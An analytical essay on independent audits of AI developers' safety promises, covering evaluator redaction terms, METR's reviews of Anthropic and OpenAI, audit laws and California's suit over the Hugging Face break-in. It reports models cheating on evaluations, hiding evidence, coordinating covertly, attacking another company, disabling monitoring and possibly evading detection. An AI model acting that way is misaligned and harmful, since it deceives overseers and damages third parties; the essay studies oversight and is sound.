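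These concerns justify correcting errors and removing secrets, but critics object when control goes further. An opinion article in Financial Express compares the arrangement to a drug trial in which the manufacturer picks the investigators and decides which findings they may publish. The article accepts that evaluators shouldn't release instructions for misuse, and points out that "correcting facts is not editorial control". It recommends that companies and evaluators settle the rules before they have a finding to dispute. That is good advice, because neither side knows before the audit whom a rule will hurt.

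A developer can redact too much without acting in bad faith. One of Reuters' sources noted that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. An honest company lawyer who is unsure about such a passage has a strong reason to cut it, because a leak would hurt the company, while most of the harm from a missing warning would fall on the public.

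The companies and evaluators also discussed having company employees observe embedded evaluators as they work. This might prevent leaks, but a company could then dispute a finding before the evaluators had written it down.

### What Anthropic can remove

Anthropic still has the right to approve reports from evaluators in the lowest of its three tiers of access. SecureBio is in that tier, and Anthropic has said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. A trial period is reasonable if Anthropic wants to see whether an evaluator can keep secrets, but it also gives an evaluator hoping for promotion to a higher tier a reason to avoid annoying the company. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing its criteria for promotion and limiting them to competence and the handling of confidential information.

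According to Clubic, Anthropic can only require redactions in the two higher tiers, and for METR these must fall within narrow categories that Anthropic fixed in advance. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives examples, such as customer data, that METR mostly can't see anyway. If the categories cover nothing else, METR's reports should need very few redactions. Clubic also reports that Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets. If Anthropic can remove those too, readers may learn much less about how quickly AI is speeding up the company's research.

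METR may say publicly that a redaction is excessive, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR can explain the nature of the removed material. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope, access and other limits of its work. A public complaint from METR would embarrass Anthropic, which should discourage careless redactions. But if METR calls a redaction excessive and Anthropic calls it essential, readers cannot judge who is right.

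In May, METR (2026) published criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, saying that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

### Apollo's terms and the attestation rule

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to the terms that Apollo posted and Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

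A stricter rule covers what Apollo learns in discussions with OpenAI employees. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it, meaning the company vouches for it, or if Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

These terms let OpenAI veto uncorroborated statements by its employees, but give it no stated right to block a conclusion that Apollo can support by other means. It is less clear whether Apollo can refuse redactions. Apollo wrote that OpenAI may "request" cuts, which suggests that it can, but OpenAI told NPR that assessors could publish after the company had redacted confidential information.

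The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose. An engineer may repeat gossip or misremember a date, while a formal statement puts the company on record. If the statement proved false, OpenAI would have misled its auditor in writing, which is harder to excuse than an employee's mistake.

The rule's weakness is that OpenAI also controls much of the independent evidence. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a model tried to switch off its monitor in May. OpenAI could decline to attest to this and also withhold the May logs on security grounds. Apollo might reproduce the behaviour in its own tests, but that would show only that the model could have done it in May. It would help if OpenAI had to answer each request for attestation by a set date and give a reason for any refusal.

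### One finding under five sets of terms

The table compares how free evaluators would be, under five sets of terms, to publish that the hacking test was late if they had found this out. Some of them were not assigned to look for such a breach.

| Terms | What the developer could do | What a reader might learn |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Block the finding, because it relies on non-public records | The whole finding if OpenAI honoured the informal understanding, and otherwise nothing |
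| METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring | Redact sensitive information from a broad summary | Perhaps that a test ran late, with no sign that anything was missing |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | Refuse permission to publish | Nothing without Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic's higher tiers | Remove material in the permitted categories | The breach and both dates, with a public objection if the evaluator disputed a cut |
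| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Seek to redact the log and the test record, and decline to attest to the engineer's remark | The breach, possibly without the dates, and that OpenAI had declined an attestation |

The hardest part of the finding to publish is that the manager knew about the delay. Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation or separate proof, such as a message in which the manager discussed it. The reported terms for Anthropic's higher tiers contain no such rule, but a careful auditor would still want evidence. If Anthropic's lawyers had already investigated the delay, their records of the investigation might be privileged and off limits.

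Readers would learn the most under Anthropic's higher tiers. Under Apollo's terms, a report could have a clear conclusion and very little evidence, but readers would know that something was missing. They might not know this under the terms of the monitoring review, because METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. That restriction doesn't match the standard practice OpenAI described to Reuters in October, although the review took place in the summer. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

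### Settling disputes over redactions

Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold when disclosure might cause harm. METR has done something similar for Anthropic's own risk reports. In 2025 it compared the redacted and unredacted drafts of the sabotage report and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) assessed the redactions in a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, against four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with the publicly stated reasons for them. But METR can't be the neutral party in a dispute over its own report. Someone else would have to read the disputed passage and rule within days, which means trusting one more person with the secret. That drawback seems small, since a reviewer needs to see only the disputed passages and could serve several developers.

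A public count of redactions would be easier to arrange but could mislead. One redaction may hide a single number or a whole chapter, and a company can leave evidence out without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. Yet the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

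A more useful report would list each redaction's category and approximate length, and whether a conclusion depends on the missing text. Even this list can reveal secrets. METR warns its staff that confirming they lack access to something reveals information by exclusion. Similarly, the label "architecture" on a cut in a chapter about hidden reasoning might show a competitor where to look. Auditors could group sensitive categories when this is a risk.

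Fixed deadlines would stop developers from blocking a report by replying slowly. Security researchers already use such deadlines. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, generally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI developer might get two weeks to comment on a draft, and longer for passages about a fault it hadn't yet fixed. The public could then learn promptly that staff had used an untested model, while the details of what the model could hack stayed secret. Developers in a hurry may ask for too many cuts, so a neutral reviewer would be especially useful alongside a deadline.

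Giving the board an unredacted copy would help when managers have something to hide. In the example, the manager who knew about the late test might also approve the redactions. Directors could spot that, but they have a duty to the company and may prefer to keep a damaging report private, particularly before a sale of shares.

A regulator has less reason to protect the company and could compare full reports from several developers. It would need secure storage and a legal exemption from releasing the reports under public-records laws. The public still wouldn't see the hidden evidence, but a developer would have less to gain from leaving a breach out of the public version if an official could read the original.

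## What outside reviews have found so far

Much of the public record comes from METR, which published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In each review, METR asked whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions about danger. It only occasionally addressed whether the company had kept its promises.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR (2026) also reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6. It asked the company more than two dozen questions and assessed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR expected the public report to eventually resemble the later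 version, so Anthropic was apparently still revising its argument while outsiders examined it.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR's May 2026 review was much more critical. In its February risk report, Anthropic had claimed a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The company used AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it understands AI research best. Opus 4.6 already scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

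METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) goes through that survey question by question. The most important question asked whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people would all have chosen it whether they each put the chance at 45% or at zero, so that answer can't support a claim that the risk is very low.

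Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have said that, after the follow-up, 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

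METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied more danger, since people may feel more pressure to be reassuring in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think this pressure was strong, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. On the form itself, Anthropic stated that it would use the form for "ruling out" a higher safety level, and in the main table it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

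Anthropic had tried to show that the model could not fully automate research. METR's larger objection was that AI might speed up research dramatically well before that point. Models could write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the direction, and progress could still become fast enough to be dangerous. METR also wanted an argument, ideally with data, for assuming that models would automate AI research before they automated dangerous work in other fields.

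METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own test results for Opus 4.6 and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the risk report.

The review had some effect. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April, then wrote two versions of the review, one for the report as it stood and one for the report as METR expected Anthropic to correct it. The second version omits the complaint about the miscounted answer but keeps those about the survey's design and the argument, which rewording the report could not fix. For future surveys, METR recommended an answer option such as "below 1%", more respondents and neutral wording. It also recommended tracking more direct signs of acceleration, such as gains in algorithmic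 efficiency.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR soon had a chance to look for the acceleration it had warned about. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

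In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that earlier rate.

The main public evidence is an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference between the two figures might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'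 models.

METR attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff described large gains in interviews and surveys, but METR called these accounts hard to interpret, which is consistent with its criticism in May. It saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year. However, its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data arrived, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems helping to build better AI systems). Other researchers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

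The assessment also bears on a commitment that Anthropic's policy ties to an early-warning threshold for automated research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development.

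In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two passages. It also reports that METR calculated, from figures in the private version, that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

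In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

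This finding comes closest to showing that a developer broke a safety commitment, but it falls well short of that. Anthropic would have broken its commitment only if it had crossed the threshold without the promised protections, and establishing that would take a separate check of the protections. METR did establish that Anthropic had been less certain in private than its public wording suggested, which nobody outside could have discovered from the published report.

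It is also hard to say whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's figure of two covers progress from every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, slightly below the threshold. The same calculation with METR's low and high figures of 1.3 and 3 gives 1.24 and 2.6. This is only a rough guide, because the causes of progress don't simply add up. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read both the assessment and Anthropic's policy, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

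Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the acceleration would help other developers speed up too. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report within weeks on where the company stood relative to its own policy, along with new safety and security measures. He also said METR's assessment was separate from the embedded evaluations Anthropic had promised in September, so it doesn't count as the first result of those evaluations.

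### The rest of Anthropic's August report

METR's review of another section of the same risk report was much more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low. Because they saw no other evidence, their agreement gives more support to Anthropic's reasoning than to the facts it relied on.

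Anthropic itself disclosed the most concrete failure in the August report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a gap in the company's classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and the company retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. METR had not reviewed the sections on those weapons in the February report. For the August report, a specialist, SecureBio, did at least conduct a pilot review of the corresponding chapter.

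Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so at the time. Such a request would be useful because managers who choose which sections outsiders read may overlook a faulty one.

### Warnings in the spring of 2026

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, compared evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about the AI agents that work inside these companies, often writing code or running experiments. METR tested the companies' best internal models and collected the companies' answers to a questionnaire, covering 16 February to 16 March. The report grouped its findings by what harm the agents could do, why they might try it and whether they would have the opportunity, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

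METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. This conclusion is tentative, and METR had not caught any company's agents doing this. The public version may also omit some faults that METR described in its private reports to the companies.

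In June, METR found more direct evidence of misbehaviour when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time. But the model kept cheating. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in another it slipped attack code into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software, and the result depended on how it scored those attempts:

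| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR therefore relied partly on the developer's own measurements for the question most relevant to OpenAI's commitments.

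OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed these incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It warned that if later models appeared better behaved, they might only have learned to evade detection, which a traditional test before release could not rule out.

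### The Hugging Face investigation

Two weeks after METR published that evaluation, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents, which had been taking part in a test of hacking ability, were probably responsible.

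OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. It planned to have METR on its premises for two days, but early drafts of the evaluators' report had gaps in their data, so OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data and run further experiments. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but if the investigation had ended on schedule, the evaluators would have based their conclusions on evidence they later found inadequate.

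METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test's scoring system worked, and that stealing the answers was a lesser motive.

These records let the evaluators establish much of what the agents wrote and did. The agents' motives are less certain, and METR described only what they seemed to be. Messages can reveal a plan, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its behaviour. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible, and restricted access to it even for its own employees. This was a sensible precaution against another attack, but such restrictions make it harder to find out whether a model would do it again.

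The investigation covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It did not settle whether OpenAI's managers broke a safety commitment by running the test as they did. That would require examining who approved the test, what they knew about the isolation and which company rules applied.

METR had pointed to the general problem in two earlier reviews. In May it warned that internal agents might operate without human knowledge, and in June it caught an OpenAI model attacking tests to learn how they worked. But it did not predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate or attack another company. The incident also weakens METR's June reassurance, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A developer may be good at finding misbehaviour in records it already reviews and still miss a serious incident elsewhere.

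### Scores from public evidence

People without inside access can still compare what companies promise with what they publish. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani could not tell what the White House pledges had changed. He then worked with Wang, Huang, Klyman and others on a more systematic review, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and scored 16 companies against it.

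OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, and a company with excellent security might disclose little about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. A low score is therefore better evidence that the public can't check whether a company kept its promise than that the company broke it.

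The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, takes a broader approach in its AI Safety Index. Outside experts give companies US-style letter grades based on public documents and a company questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans to prevent loss of control over much more capable AI.

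The index grades how good a company's safety work looks to the experts. A company could keep every promise it made and still get a D because it had promised very little, scoring below a company that broke an ambitious promise. The index is useful for comparing companies' general efforts, but a developer's overall grade doesn't show whether it kept a particular promise.

Scorers who rely on public evidence also miss whatever the developer leaves out. In August 2026, they could have read that AI had not yet doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, but not that the company privately considered it plausible that AI had. The questionnaire helps a little because companies answer questions they might otherwise avoid, but scorers still have to rely on what the companies report about themselves.

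### Many errors, no established breach

Outside reviewers have been good at finding errors in reasoning. METR found a survey that could not support Anthropic's conclusion, a miscounted answer and an argument that overlooked faster research. It later found that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. These errors matter because a developer may use the same reasoning to decide whether a model needs stronger protections. In both cases, though, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall judgement of the risk.

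Developers have fixed fewer problems than reviewers have found, and outsiders have confirmed hardly any of the fixes. OpenAI changed its procedure for testing gpt-oss after outside criticism, and Anthropic revised its report on Opus 4.6 during METR's review. Outside researchers have also found weaknesses in how both companies monitor their internal agents. The evaluators had not verified OpenAI's fixes, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

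None of the reviews described here established that a developer had breached a safety commitment. This should give readers little reassurance, because hardly any of the reviewers looked for a breach. They assessed how capable a model was, how dangerous it might be, or whether a company's argument was sound.

None of these reviews is publicly known to have **stopped a release**, either. METR lists 12 evaluations it carried out in partnership with developers, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and all the models in them reached customers. METR published its summary on Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model. Anthropic may have heard the findings earlier, but the public could not have used them to argue for a delay. Some reviews came long after launch. Customers had been using Opus 4.6 for months when METR criticised the argument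 about it in May.

The list may leave out some successes. If a developer abandoned a model after a private warning, perhaps neither side would publish the evaluation. An evaluator's questions may also lead a company to improve a safeguard before launch without anyone recording the connection.

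## What follows when an audit finds a broken commitment

In the running example, staff at the imaginary developer began using a model on 3 March, nine days before anyone tested it for hacking ability, and a manager knew. An auditor can establish and publish this but has no power to do more. Others can act on the finding, though in most cases they don't have to. Managers can repair the procedure, directors can overrule managers, customers can leave, insurers can raise their prices, and regulators and courts can impose penalties.

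### Managers and directors

Managers can act fastest. They could cut off staff access to the model that afternoon, search the records for other late tests, and block access to every new model until someone files a test result. But they also have the most to lose by admitting the breach, and in this example one of them was involved. If the model passed its test on 12 March, they may decide that the delay did no harm and leave the procedure unchanged.

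A developer's board can overrule its executives if it hears about the breach. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement. It required a committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The committee can halt a release, which no outside evaluator can do.

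Directors also have a personal reason to read an audit report. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, lets shareholders sue directors who knowingly ignored warnings about a risk central to the business. A director who has received an auditor's report can't easily claim ignorance. Boeing's shareholders brought such a case after two 737 MAX crashes and settled it in 2021 for $237.5 million. But insurers paid the settlement, so directors' own savings are at less risk than one might expect from its size.

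### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, that gives auditors and boards a formal role in AI safety. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

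The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, particularly for hacking and for biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

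The imaginary developer's late test would be a failed control, so under the Accord the auditor's report should reach the board committee. National Law Review points out that the Accord doesn't prescribe what a committee must do about a serious problem or require anyone to publish the audit. The committee could therefore approve a new checklist and tell nobody outside the company.

The Accord creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It lets each company choose its own auditor and doesn't specify auditors' qualifications or methods. Trump called it "morally binding". Zachary Basu of Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

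Some of these gaps may close, since the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the Accord says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But the Accord's audit covers only whether a company's controls work, so a developer could satisfy all four layers and still break a promise about something else, such as how much computing power it devotes to safety research.

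### A broken promise as a deceptive practice

A voluntary promise may have legal force once a company makes it in public. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, reports the argument that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, could punish signatories that break their promises.

The FTC can act against deceptive business practices. It has to show that a company made a statement or omission that was likely to mislead reasonable customers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The Accord's wording helps show both. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories' statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company that had never hired an auditor would find that statement hard to defend in court. The signatories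 also presented safe development as a way to build trust with customers, which helps show that the commitment was material.

The FTC has used this power against technology companies. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and the resulting order required outside assessments of the company's privacy programme every two years. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating that order. The assessments were of little use. PwC, the accounting firm that carried them out, reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from early 2015 to early 2017. During that period Facebook learned that an outside developer had passed millions of users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

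The deception argument is much weaker for most safety commitments than for a plain failure to hire an auditor. Controls can fail even if it was accurate to call them "robust". A company that sincerely promised to test early and then fell behind has broken its promise, but it didn't necessarily deceive anyone by making it. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company repeated a statement after managers knew it was untrue, which an auditor's dated records could help prove. Materiality is also hard to show, because the people most at risk from an untested model capable of hacking may never have bought anything from its developer.

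The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually has to obtain an order and wait for the company to violate it, as it did with Facebook. In 2021 the Supreme Court also restricted the FTC's power to recover customers' money through the courts.

The Cato Institute, which likes the Accord, worries that an administration could punish developers it dislikes with little need for justification, because nobody has said which sanctions the government could use or whether a favourable audit would protect a company from them. The Institute also notes that a new developer that never signed would have no commitment to break. I think this is a more general flaw in relying on deception law, which exposes a developer that makes precise promises to more legal risk than a competitor that promises nothing.

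### What the audit laws require

Illinois has gone furthest on audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits of large frontier developers. The table compares the main laws as they stand in December 2026. In these laws, a framework is a developer's published account of how it manages catastrophic risks.

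| Law | Who faces the check | Who checks, and against what | Who receives the result | Cost of a failure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | An independent auditor, yearly, against the law's section on frameworks | The public, a state agency and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Signed; takes effect January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
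| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developers that volunteer | Auditors the state has designated or registered, using recognised methods | The client; SB 813 requires no publication of audit results | No penalty for declining an audit | Signed; state criteria due by January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | State officials, against the developer's framework and reporting duties | State officials, with some documents public | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Signed; takes effect January 2027 |
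| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office, against the Act; the code adds outside evaluators | The AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; power to fine since August 2026 |

Under the Illinois law, the imaginary developer would have to give its auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor would need proven expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that the developer would have to post a summary and a redacted report, and send them to the state within 30 days. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the developer would also have to keep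 the report for the life of the model plus five years.

These are better terms than most evaluators have today. But DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that the audit covers only the section of the law about frameworks. The auditor would have to check a promise of early hacking tests if the developer had made it in its framework, but could ignore the same promise in a blog post. The auditor also has to decide whether the developer "substantially complied", and a developer that ran one test nine days late might pass.

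In Illinois, an adverse audit report doesn't trigger a penalty by itself. The attorney general would have to bring a case, and nobody else can, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The fine would be small for a large developer, since $1 million is about 53 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

California's two new laws regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to use them. SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state designates as competent to assess AI risks. They may charge market rates but can't accept payment that depends on the result, and the state must set procedures for suspending those that misrepresent their work. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

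Under the text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organisations. If somebody sues a developer for harm caused by its AI, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier draft presumed that a developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have given developers equally strong reasons to seek an audit and to look for a lenient auditor. The legislature was probably right to drop the presumption, but the final law gives developers little reason to volunteer for an audit.

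California already had a law with more direct consequences for a broken promise. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks and bars them from making materially false statements about whether they do. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Neither this law nor New York's RAISE Act requires an outside auditor, so both states have to discover violations some other way.

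Mandatory incident reports won't always fill this gap. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. A late test that caused no damage probably wouldn't count as an incident, so the developer could break its promise without having to report it.

The EU's AI Act has the largest penalties. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, a 3% fine would be $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. The European Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Outside checking comes mainly through a voluntary code of practice that helps providers show they comply. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. They send their risk reports to the AI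 Office, normally without redactions. This process is closer to evaluating models than to auditing promises, but the AI Office can investigate breaches of the Act whatever the developer promised.

The FRONTIER Act, still a bill in Congress, would have outside experts judge the remaining risk, so they could object to a weak promise even if the developer had kept it. An Illinois auditor mostly checks whether the developer followed its own rules.

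### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, using older and broader laws than those in the table. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public, and of creating a public nuisance by endangering other people's computer systems.

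Broken assurances are central to the first claim in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Breaking an internal policy can make a public assurance false, even though the policy itself isn't a public promise. If OpenAI told customers that it supervised every dangerous test while its managers were waiving the rule that required supervision, the state would have a strong deception case.

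Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though these incidents are not all confirmed cyberattacks. It has also said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

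Outside findings play a smaller part in the complaint's introduction, where California credits OpenAI and unnamed "third parties" with identifying similar attacks. The state's figure of about 700 agents matches the one METR published in August. But METR and Redwood Research had not examined whether OpenAI's managers broke a commitment, so California had no audit finding of a breach to rely on.

The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has cited the outside review in its defence. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had commissioned and published an independent report, strengthened its safeguards and notified affected organisations. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The report is good evidence that OpenAI was fairly open after the attack,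 but weak evidence against the claim that it misled people beforehand.

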